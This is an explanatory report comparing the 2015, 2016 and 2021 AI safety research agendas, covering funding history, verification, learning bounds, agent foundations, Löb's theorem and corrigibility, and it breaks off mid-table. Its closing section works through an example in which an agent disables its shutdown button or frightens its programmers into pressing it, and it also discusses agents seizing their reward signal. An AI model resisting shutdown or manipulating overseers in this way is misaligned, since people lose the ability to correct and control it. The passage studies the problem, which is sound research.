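# AI safety research agendas from 2015 to 2021 compared

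## The three documents and the ideas needed to read them

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Early researchers disagreed about what the work should consist of, and some published research agendas, which list problems they wanted others to work on, with reasons and suggested approaches. The three agendas compared here are *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, where ML stands for machine learning. Their short names in this report are the 2015 priorities, the 2016 paper and the 2021 paper.

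A graduate student looking for a topic can choose a problem from an agenda of this kind, and the authors usually try to make that easy. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for their problems, while Hendrycks and colleagues rated theirs by importance, neglect and tractability with new researchers in mind. A funder can use the list to decide what to pay for, as happened in 2015. An agenda also shows what its authors consider outside the subject. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and economic policy, but treated all of it as separate from the problem they wrote about.

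| | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2015 | 2016 | 2021 |
| Authors | Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey, Max Tegmark | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman, Dan Mané | Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Employers | UC Berkeley, Oxford, MIT | Google Brain (three authors), Stanford, UC Berkeley, OpenAI | UC Berkeley (two authors), Google, OpenAI |
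| Occasion | A conference in January 2015 | Rapid progress in machine learning | New risks from large models, and five years of hindsight |
| Intended readers | AI researchers, with economists, lawyers and philosophers | Machine-learning researchers | Technical machine-learning researchers |
| Top-level problems | 7 (three short-term areas, four long-term) | 5 | 4 |
| References | 85 | 170 | 210 |

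The problem counts are not directly comparable. The four long-term headings of Russell and colleagues repeat the four parts of their third short-term area, so a stricter count would be lower. Hendrycks and colleagues divide their four areas into twelve problems.

### The open letter and the grants

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) came out of "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute was then a volunteer-run organisation based in Boston, with Tegmark as its president. Russell and colleagues drew on input from attendees, and credit Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah with a large part in the first draft. An early version is dated 23 January, and the final text appeared in AI Magazine, volume 36, number 4.

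An open letter went out with the document. Galef (2015) announced it on the institute's site on 11 January 2015, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, although the institute's current page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), shows 28 October 2015. On the day of the announcement, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported over 70 signatories in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Russell and colleagues put the number at over 8,000, and the counter on the institute's page has since reached 11,251.

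Signatories of the letter agreed only that research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely, and that researchers can already pursue concrete directions. The attached list gives examples of these directions, though Russell and colleagues describe the signatures as support for the priorities in their document. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that worked on the mathematics of very advanced AI. These four probably would not have ranked the problems in the same order.

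Still, the letter attracted funding. On 15 January 2015 CSER (2015) reported that Elon Musk had given $10 million for a research programme that the institute would run. Musk explained that leading AI researchers were calling the subject important and that he agreed with them, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. When the institute invited proposals, it told applicants in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) that it wanted the sort of research described in the priorities document. The agenda was therefore guiding a funder within months of its first draft.

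The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to give them about $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supplied $1,186,000. (The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the first round as $6.5 million.) The institute backed work on learning human preferences from behaviour, the economic effects of AI, superintelligent systems and human control over weapons. It also recommended $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

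Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. Its staff suspected that small budgets and long application forms had deterred some strong applicants from leading institutions, though they had not been able to ask them. Because the list of winners also reflects who thought a small grant was worth the paperwork, it is a poor guide to which research the 2015 priorities treated as most worthwhile.

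### Who wrote what

Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote both the 2016 and 2021 papers, but nobody who wrote the 2015 priorities co-wrote either. An item on the 2015 list may therefore be missing from the 2016 one only because different people wrote the two lists, not because anyone changed their mind. A difference between the 2016 and 2021 lists is somewhat better evidence of a change of view because the papers share two authors, though those two had different co-authors each time.

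The groups knew each other, though. Steinhardt and Christiano, both graduate students at the time, signed the letter that the institute published. Amodei, as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first round of grant applications. Amodei and colleagues thank Dewey, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities, for discussions. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association for AI research in 2015, gave comments on both the 2015 priorities and the 2021 paper.

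Christiano is the closest link. He co-wrote one of the works that Russell and colleagues cite, a piece of mathematical theory about programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. He then won a grant from the institute, with a recommended sum of $50,000, for a project called *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. He proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if involved. According to the acknowledgements of Amodei and colleagues, the institute's programme supported Christiano's work on the 2016 paper, though he did a minority of it as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. Money raised around the 2015 priorities therefore helped to pay for the 2016 paper, which people often treat as the break with those priorities.

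### The machine-learning terms

An *agent* is a system that perceives an environment and chooses actions in it. Amodei and colleagues illustrate their problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot perceives its environment, the office, through a camera and acts using its wheels and mop. A program that trades shares is also an agent, even though it has no body.

The *objective function* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise. For the robot, it might be the number of messes removed in an hour. Anything else the designers wanted, such as an unbroken vase, affects the robot's choices only if it also affects that number.

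In machine learning, designers supply data and an objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. *Supervised learning* uses examples that come with the right answer. To build a speech recogniser, engineers collect recordings with correct transcripts, and the algorithm reduces the mismatch between these and the system's own transcripts. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent isn't given the right answers. It tries actions and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. A program that learns a video game this way might receive the points it scores as reward. It learns to maximise the expected total reward over time (designers often count later rewards for less), so a move that loses points now can be worth making if it earns more later.

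A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A very small network might have a single weight, w, and multiply its input by w. If the input is 2, the correct output is 6, and w starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and the squared error, (2w − 6)², is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 4(2w − 6), or −16, so raising w lowers the error. Raising w by one tenth of the slope's size brings it to 2.6. The output is then 5.2, and the error is 0.64. Training repeats such steps over many examples, adjusting all the weights at once.

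Nobody writes down the rule that results from training. Hendrycks and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on older software practice. They note that programmers control ordinary software with explicit instructions, whereas a learned system runs on "inscrutable weights". A programmer who wants to know why a conventional payroll program produced a wrong figure can look for the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line.

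A *large pretrained model* is a very big network trained on a broad mass of data, such as text from the internet, before anyone applies it to a particular task. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is one example. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained them to. They contrast it with early networks trained on images of handwritten digits, whose limits were plain because they could do little except classify such images. The two earlier agendas predate models like GPT-3, and Amodei and colleagues discussed only reinforcement-learning agents and supervised systems.

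### Agent theory, verification and experiment

Arguments about "theory" and "practice" in AI safety tend to run together three kinds of work that have little in common.

*Formal agent theory* is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason and decide, without reference to any particular trained system. Russell and colleagues list several open problems in this area, and six of their 85 references are technical reports from MIRI. One of the problems is uncertainty about logic. Standard probability theory assigns a probability of one to everything that follows from what an agent already knows. An agent that obeyed the theory could never be unsure of the trillionth digit of pi, but any real machine will be unsure of it until it has done the calculation. The problem is to find rules for how such a machine should reason in the meantime. A researcher can work on this with pen and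 paper, and success would be a theorem or a better definition, but a theorem would not settle whether the result applies to a machine that somebody actually builds.

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a definite program or design meets a written specification. The standard example, which Russell and colleagues use, is seL4, an operating-system core that its makers checked against a formal description of what it should do. Amodei and colleagues mention a similar success with the American collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Alex Aiken, who won one of the 2015 grants the institute announced, wanted to extend the method to AI software by building a system that updates probabilistic beliefs and proves that its updates obey the laws of probability. The method's weak point is the specification, since a system can fully meet a bad one.

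In *experiments on trained systems*, researchers train a system, place it in chosen conditions and measure what happens. Amodei and colleagues suggest training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then testing whether its stated confidence remains accurate on noisy or accented speech. A good result applies to the conditions tested and gives some reason, but not proof, to expect the same in similar conditions.

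Agent theory and verification are the easiest to confuse, because both produce proofs. Someone doing verification on the cleaning robot might prove that its controller never drives the wheels above a set speed. An agent theorist would ask whether any agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and whether defining goals differently would remove that reason. An experimenter would train the robot in an office, move it to a factory floor and count the breakages.

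The categories overlap. Russell and colleagues place the problem of self-modifying systems under verification, but the work looks much more like agent theory than like checking an operating system. The obstacle there is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about systems like itself. Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda is largely experimental, but it also calls for certifications of robustness, which are proofs about trained networks. Amodei and colleagues already drew this distinction in 2016. They wrote that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine-learning systems, placed MIRI's work at "a more philosophical level", and described their own focus as the empirical study of practical problems.

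We compare the three lists to see how descriptions of the work changed between 2015 and 2021, and whether the reasons were good. A common account is that the field moved from the formal theory of agents to empirical machine learning. That could mean that researchers lost interest in agent theory, that they gave up on verification, or that new people arrived who had never cared much for either. Each of these would need a different justification. The common account also leaves out law and economics, which Russell and colleagues put first on their list.

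## The 2015 priorities and their demand for guarantees

The list includes law and economics because Russell and colleagues defined the goal as AI that benefits society and is "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". AI researchers, they wrote, had so far concentrated on techniques that are neutral about purpose, such as route planners, which work equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. Research into making the results good for society would enlarge the field. It would also need economists, lawyers and philosophers, because a lorry that drives itself perfectly can still leave its former driver without an income.

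The demand for guarantees comes from the longer research priorities document, and much of its computer-science part is about how far proof can meet that demand. The open letter that Russell and colleagues signed doesn't use the word "guaranteed", so someone who thought guarantees impossible could have signed it in good faith.

### The insurance argument

The short-term half of the list concerns systems that engineers were already developing in 2015, such as self-driving cars, automated trading and autonomous weapons. Russell and colleagues quote a 1994 warning by the AI researchers Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents unless somebody has a credible way to make them safe. On this view, safety research helps AI advance, because people won't benefit from technology such as self-driving cars if nobody trusts it.

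The long-term half concerns systems that would learn from experience as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Nobody had built one, and researchers disagreed widely about whether anyone soon would. Russell and colleagues argue that even a small chance of building such systems justifies the research, as long as it isn't negligible, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. If a $300,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300, so a premium of about that size is reasonable.

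The 2015 priorities paper argues that few people could confidently call the chance negligible, and cites experts who dismissed other technologies too soon. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence of how often such dismissals are wrong, and someone could easily compile a similar list of AI forecasts that promised too much. But the argument requires only that confident dismissal is unsafe, which a sceptic can accept. Members of a panel that the main American AI association convened in 2008–09 more or less accepted it. They were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines, but still thought it worth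 finding better ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave.

The comparison with insurance is weakest at the payout. An insurer owes the money by contract, whereas research done in 2015 might prove useless for the machines somebody eventually builds. So the argument supports spending something, but a funder can't use it to choose which problems to spend it on. Russell and colleagues partly address this by giving the long-term half the same four headings as the short-term computer science. Proofs about low-level software, for example, would be worth having even if very capable AI never arrived, though the theory of machines that rewrite themselves would then be harder to justify.

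### Questions for economists and lawyers

Russell and colleagues wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how wages would then change. Some had argued that AI would make humanity much richer overall, but Russell and colleagues worried about who would get the money. Automation might push incomes further towards a power law, in which a few people at the top receive a very large share, and the gap might follow lines of race, class and gender. They also wanted to know which markets, such as finance and insurance, AI could disrupt by predicting how people behave, and whether GDP per head would still be a sensible guide to policy in a heavily automated economy.

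Their policy questions range from apprenticeships and tax to a basic income, but they did not think money alone would make up for losing work. Aristocrats in antiquity had no need to work, and many citizens of Qatar have none today, but people who lose their jobs often suffer unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation. The Future of Life Institute's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, divides the problem of explaining this difference into questions that a social scientist could start on. These include how strongly low employment is correlated with depression, crime or drug abuse, and which cultural differences matter. In one study it cites, visibly long working hours were associated with higher perceived status in the United States and lower status in Europe. Another question is how far ahead anyone can predict an industry's automation: twenty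 years, ten years, six months, or not at all.

The first legal item is liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, Russell and colleagues write, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes, because the people saved would never know it and the families of those who died would know whom to sue. That prospect might lead a maker to keep a life-saving car off the market, so the choice of liability rule also affects safety. Russell and colleagues also ask how a car should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property, and whether national standards should govern that trade-off. On privacy, they ask how the right should apply once AI can interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails. They suggest several criteria for comparing policies, including whether anyone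 can check compliance and whether the policy would stifle useful technology.

Autonomous weapons get the longest set of questions. Can such weapons comply with humanitarian law? If states want to ban them, can anyone define autonomy precisely enough and enforce the ban? If states allow them, who is responsible for what the weapons do? Might they start a war by accident, or make leaders more willing to fight one? Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of these weapons, gave a presentation on them at the Puerto Rico conference, and Russell and colleagues cite her work and thank her for comments. In *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the inclusion of weapons and highlighted the computer-science part, where keeping a weapon under meaningful human control is a technical problem as well as a legal one.

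Most of these items are questions without methods, and a researcher would have to narrow them considerably before starting work. The sourcing is also uneven. The reference for the question about humanitarian law is an article on environmental treaties that has "autonomous" in its title. This is presumably a mistake, and it remains in the version that Russell and colleagues published in AI Magazine.

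### Building the system right

Russell and colleagues divide the computer science research into four areas. Verification concerns the question "Did I build the system right?", and validity concerns "Did I build the right system?" Security concerns how to keep unauthorised people from manipulating the system. Control concerns the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Verification offers the main hope of a guarantee. Running AI on a verified operating system would be a start, but Russell and colleagues also wanted proofs about the design of the AI itself. They suggested building an agent from separate modules, proving something about each one, and combining the results according to how the modules connect. Suppose an engineer proves that a cleaning robot's estimate of its own position is never more than 5 centimetres out, and separately that its steering keeps the estimated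 position at least 15 centimetres from every obstacle on its map. If the map is right, the robot's true position is always at least 10 centimetres from any obstacle. They said that nobody yet had the formal "algebra" needed to define and compare richer designs, such as agents that deliberate and react at the same time.

The program's environment is a bigger difficulty. Ordinary software is correct or incorrect relative to a known machine, but the designer of a robot knows only part of the environment it will work in. An engineer might therefore prove a weaker claim, such as that a car brakes whenever it registers a pedestrian ahead, rather than that it never hits one. That proof needs no model of the street, but it doesn't cover pedestrians the car's sensors miss.

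Designers who can't know the environment in advance have a reason to let the system learn about it, but learning makes proof even harder. The standard theoretical result is a *probably approximately correct* bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. The δ allows for an unlucky set of training examples, and the ε allows for some remaining error.

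A simple case shows why such bounds need so much data. Let the learner choose from a finite set of |H| rules, at least one of them perfect, and let it pick any rule that fits all m training examples. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule survives is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm). To push this down to δ, the learner needs

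m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. Now take a small neural network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits. It can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules, so ln|H| is about 22 million. For an error of at most 1% (ε = 0.01), the formula requires about 2.2 billion labelled examples. The choice of δ hardly matters, since even δ = 0.001 adds only 7 to the 22 million. The network might well reach 99% accuracy with far less data, but this theorem would not promise it.

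Russell and colleagues object that the samples these bounds require are "prohibitively large", and that the bounds hold mostly in somewhat unrealistic settings. In supervised learning, the training examples must be independent draws from the same source as the later cases, which isn't true of a speech recogniser trained on studio recordings and then installed in a car. In reinforcement learning, the bounds mostly cover a single agent of simple design that can observe everything relevant. An office cleaning robot, by contrast, can't see through a closed door and shares the space with people. Even a good bound on the algorithm wouldn't show that the code implements it correctly.

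"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) mentions some partial remedies, such as a "partial program", in which the designer fixes the structure of the agent's behaviour and leaves only certain choices to learning. Although the paper supports the use of proofs, it concludes that much remains to be done before anyone can be highly confident that a learning agent will meet its design criteria in realistic conditions.

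Another paper from the same circle, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, allows that good software-engineering standards may do more than formal verification to build confidence in large AI systems. It also raises the possibility that verification will still be too expensive when some team gets close to building a superintelligence. For that case, it suggests more modest work, which includes finding out which kinds of bug are most hazardous (for example, those that ordinary testing misses and that appear only after long use), making programming languages raise an error when a number grows too large to store, and checking the quality of popular machine-learning libraries.

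### Building the right system

A verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a robot vacuum cleaner, φ might be that every piece of furniture reflects the robot's infrared beam, and ψ that the robot never hits the furniture. Russell and colleagues describe two ways the robot can still disappoint its owner even if the proof is correct.

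In the first case, φ is false because the owner has a glass table. The beam passes through the glass, and the robot drives into the table's leg. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to homes where φ holds.

In the second, the robot satisfies ψ and the owner still dislikes the result. Russell and colleagues take their example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum that can empty its own container is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it will dump the dirt, clean it up, and dump it again. If there are 10 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot that cleans once collects 10 grams, while one that repeats the cycle a hundred times collects a kilogram and does a hundred times better by the stated requirement. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

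The two kinds of failure can also combine. Suppose the requirement ψ is that the robot picks up every loose object less than a centimetre wide, and the assumption φ is that everything of that size on the floor is dirt. If somebody drops an earring, φ is false, and the robot meets ψ by picking up the earring. While φ held, nobody had any reason to notice that ψ was a poor description of what they wanted. The requirement for the robot that dumps its dirt, by contrast, is wrong in every home.

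A proof can't show that the requirement ψ is itself the right one, because a proof only connects one formal statement to another. To prove that ψ leads to a beneficial robot, the engineer would need a formal statement of "beneficial", and Russell and colleagues point out that there isn't one. If somebody wrote one, the engineer could check ψ against it, but would then have to ask whether the new statement captures what people want. Cleanliness of the floor is a better requirement than grams of dirt, but a robot could satisfy it by keeping everyone out of the room. People who verify ordinary software have the same problem, and often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code.

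A proof can therefore guarantee ψ wherever φ is true, but it can't guarantee benefits, because the theorem has no term for them. Taken literally, the sentence about guaranteed benefits requires more than Russell and colleagues think proof can deliver. It makes more sense as an aim for all four areas together, with proof covering the part that researchers have formalised.

Choosing ψ is then partly an ethical question, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls for ethicists and engineers to work on it together. One reason is that a car with half a second to brake can't use a moral standard that takes longer than that to compute, so someone has to design a simpler rule and decide whether it is close enough to the standard.

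### Security and control

Proofs help with security because many attacks exploit bugs. Russell and colleagues cite Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two flaws in widely used software, as vulnerabilities that a carefully designed combination of hardware and software could make much rarer. They don't expect to eliminate every flaw, since a proof holds only when its assumptions φ do, and an attacker can look for cases where φ fails. They also think attackers will probably use machine learning, and suggest that defenders use it to detect intrusions and analyse malicious software.

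For much more capable systems, security has to address danger from the system itself as well as from outside attackers. If nobody has solved validity and control by the time such systems exist, engineers may need "containers", restricted environments that keep a system with undesirable behaviour from doing harm outside. Containing an arbitrary system might prove too hard, so Russell and colleagues suggest designing the AI and its container together, each with the other's weaknesses in mind.

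In the short term, control means keeping a person in the loop, where the system waits for approval, or on the loop, where the person watches and can step in. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses automated vehicles as its test case, with questions about when the car should hand over to the driver and which decisions most need human judgement. In the long term, a system that pursues a task has a reason to avoid shutdown, so the paper calls for research on corrigible systems, which would not resist being shut down.

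### Machine learning in the long-term half

Machine learning is mainly an obstacle to proof in the short-term half, but it becomes a research subject in the long-term half. Russell and colleagues ask how a system's learned version of a human concept will carry over to radically new situations. For example, a network that learned "injury" from hospital records might have to apply it to a kind of accident that has never happened before. If some concepts did carry over reliably, designers could use them to state tasks and limits for very capable systems. Little work existed on the question, and Russell and colleagues thought both theory and experiment could be useful.

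They also expected learning to help solve the problem of choosing ψ. Writing down everything people care about looked impractical. In 2015, nobody could come close to translating even one body of law literally into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Such a translation would also have worked badly, because legislators rely on human judges to apply the law flexibly. Rewarding good behaviour is risky too, because a sufficiently capable agent may take control of the reward signal. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had been working on since the 1990s, the system instead watches what someone does and infers which preferences would explain it.

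So the common account is wrong if it means that machine learning was absent in 2015. But experiments on trained systems are nearly absent. Russell and colleagues briefly call for test-beds and for experiments on simple systems that seek resources or protect themselves, but they don't say what a researcher should train or measure.

### The January draft and the published text

Russell and colleagues already had the structure, the insurance argument and the passage on φ and ψ in the January draft, and published all of it with mostly light editing. A few changes affect the content.

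| Passage | January 2015 | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for autonomous weapons | Asks how to distribute it | Asks how to keep it with specific human actors |
| Misuse of autonomous weapons | No question | Asks whether oppressors or terrorists would favour them |
| Guarantees for learning algorithms | Suggests research into strong statements about their performance | Omits the suggestion |
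| Inferring preferences from behaviour | Assumes that the observed actor is a reinforcement learner | Assumes that the actor is rational or nearly so |
| The charge of being "anti-AI" | No reply | Rejects it |

The change on weapons matters most. Commanders, manufacturers and programmers can spread responsibility among themselves until no particular person is accountable for a death. In the published text, Russell and colleagues assume that an identifiable person should be accountable, and ask only how to arrange the chain of command so that someone is.

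Omitting the suggestion about learning algorithms looks more like tidying than a change of mind. The long-term half of the published version still describes strong guarantees for machine learning as a topic highlighted earlier, although the sentence that came closest to highlighting them is gone. The demand that the benefits be guaranteed is worded identically in both versions.

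## The formal theory of agents and the case for starting there

Guarantees about very capable machines require a theory of how such machines ought to reason, and Russell and colleagues include work on such a theory in several items on their long-term list. Much of this material came from MIRI, which announced its own agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Other sources included a 1995 paper that Russell co-wrote on decisions under limited computing time.

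In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (MIRI's later title for the agenda), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, how to state goals that would be good for people, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers fix their mistakes. Most of the agenda is about reliability, because that question had produced the most problems researchers could start on. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification crucial but left it out because plenty of people were already working on it.

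### Reasoning, deciding and learning what to value

Most mathematical models of learning put the agent outside the environment it learns about. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model, the agent receives a stream of ones and zeros and has to predict the next digit. The stream could come from any computer program. The agent first gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. It then drops the programs that predict wrongly. Marcus Hutter extended the model in 2000 to agents that act and receive rewards.

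A real robot is part of the environment it learns about. Its processor warms the air, and someone can trip over its cable. The robot should therefore consider only environments that contain its own program, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody knew how to describe the set of such environments or say which of them were simple.

Another problem with Hutter's model is that the reward depends only on what the agent observes, so a capable agent could score well by taking over its own camera. Soares and Fallenstein would rather score the state of the world, for example by how much diamond it contains. But if "diamond" is defined as a certain arrangement of atoms, and the agent has learned a model of physics in which atoms aren't the basic objects, the designers have to specify how to identify diamond in that model.

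Decisions become puzzling when two agents' choices are correlated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Now suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. The usual method compares the program's two options while holding the opponent's choice fixed. Defecting then pays $2 more if the copy cooperates and $1 more if it defects, so the program defects. The copy does the same, and each gets $1. But the two programs would always make the same choice, so a program that cooperated would have got $3.

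A better method would account for that link, but nobody had a general rule for telling when one exists. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time. If the agent could count on a 98% match whatever it chose, cooperating would be worth 0.98 × $3 = $2.94, and defecting would be worth 0.98 × $1 + 0.02 × $5 = $1.08.

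Soares and Fallenstein illustrate uncertainty about logic with a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone with the full plans but only a minute to study them might reasonably give each chute a probability of one half. Standard probability theory rules this out, just as it rules out doubt about the digits of pi. A reasoner could instead treat both outcomes as possible until it finds a contradiction in one of them, but it would still need sensible initial probabilities. Hutter and colleagues proposed such probabilities in 2013, but two other researchers showed in the same year that no program can approximate them.

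Even an agent that reasoned perfectly would need good goals, and Soares and Fallenstein, like Russell and colleagues, wanted it to learn them. Suppose the programmers label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits might be that people value human-shaped things with happy faces, and an agent that followed this rule could fill the world with smiling puppets. To avoid that, the agent would have to notice that none of its examples distinguished people from puppets, and ask the programmers about the difference. It should also know which gaps in its examples matter, since some details, such as whether there was a breeze, are irrelevant to what people value.

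Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this by itself, because an agent can understand what its designers meant without caring about it. For example, people know that sex evolved for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build a more capable agent to take over from it, can't check in advance what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know the best actions, and the successor would be no cleverer. MIRI named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, such as the rules the successor follows.

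*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies this with a small model. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests better ones. Nobody fully trusts this component, so each suggestion must come with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The proof uses a fixed set of axioms and rules, T, such as the standard axioms of mathematics. The agent checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

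Now the component suggests handing over to a successor that works in the same way and uses the same T. Write S(a) for "action a is at least as good as the fallback", and □S(a) for "T proves S(a)". The obvious argument for the handover goes like this:

1. The successor departs from the fallback only if it has a proof in T that its action is at least as good. The agent can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
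2. So for any such action a, □S(a) holds.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so □S(a) → S(a).
4. So S(a) holds, and the successor will never do worse than the fallback.

People would use the same argument to justify building the first agent. But the agent accepts only proofs in T, so it would have to prove step 3 inside T, and Löb's theorem prevents this. In words, if T can prove that a sentence is true provided T proves it, then T can already prove the sentence. In symbols, for any sentence φ:

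if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

where T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ. So T can vouch for its own proofs only in the case of sentences that it proves anyway. If it could establish step 3 for every action, it would also prove S(a) for every action, including the worst one available. And if it could vouch for its proofs of every sentence, φ could be "0 = 1", and T would prove that too.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and we add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means T proves φ.

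An agent that uses the standard axioms therefore can't complete the argument for a successor that uses the same axioms, even if the two are otherwise identical. It could check each of the successor's actions separately, but then the successor couldn't be smarter than the agent.

One way round this is to start with stronger axioms and give each successor weaker ones. Let T₀ be the standard axioms, and let each later system add the axiom that the previous system's proofs are sound. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀, but the handovers have to stop after seven. Fallenstein and Soares prefer a result in which each system in an endless sequence trusts the next. This works only for a restricted class of sentences, which includes claims that the AI never destroys the world, as long as a computer could check the claim for any given moment.

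An agent can also trust its successors too much. If such an agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when, it reasons that it can wait, because its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent limited to the standard axioms can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button now. A good solution has to let the agent trust its successor without letting it put things off forever.

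Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", by Christiano and others, studies programs that read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and let φ be "both cooperate". If φ has a proof, both programs will find it, given enough time, and cooperate. So □φ → φ, and because T can prove this from the code, Löb's theorem gives a proof of φ, and both programs cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, such a program finds no proof and defects too, so the opponent can't exploit it.

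How much this problem matters depends on whether future machines will rely on proofs. In *New report* (2015), MIRI thought a real agent was unlikely to base its behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of reasoning about something too complex to predict in detail. Fallenstein and Soares add that a system Christiano helped to design, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to formal logic, although the system was closely related to the proof-based ones. Russell and colleagues left open whether other strong methods of verification would have similar problems. More recently, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) presented two sets of axioms for knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

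### The shutdown button

An agent's programmers also need to be able to correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that a corrigible agent must tolerate correction and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair a broken safety device or at least report it, and any new agent it builds must be corrigible too. They study a very small version of the problem, in which an agent that maximises expected utility has a button that should turn it off.

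Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from being shut down. The programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.1, and the agent can disable the button, which lowers its utility by 0.5. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If it disables the button, it is sure to finish the task and gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so it disables the button.

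An obvious remedy is to compensate the agent for being shut down, but if the compensation is too generous, the agent will try to cause the shutdown. The table assumes that the agent can also ensure the button is pressed, perhaps by frightening the programmers, for the same penalty of 0.5.

| Compensation for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Provoke a press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
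| 0 | 9 | 9.5 | −0.5 | Disables the button |
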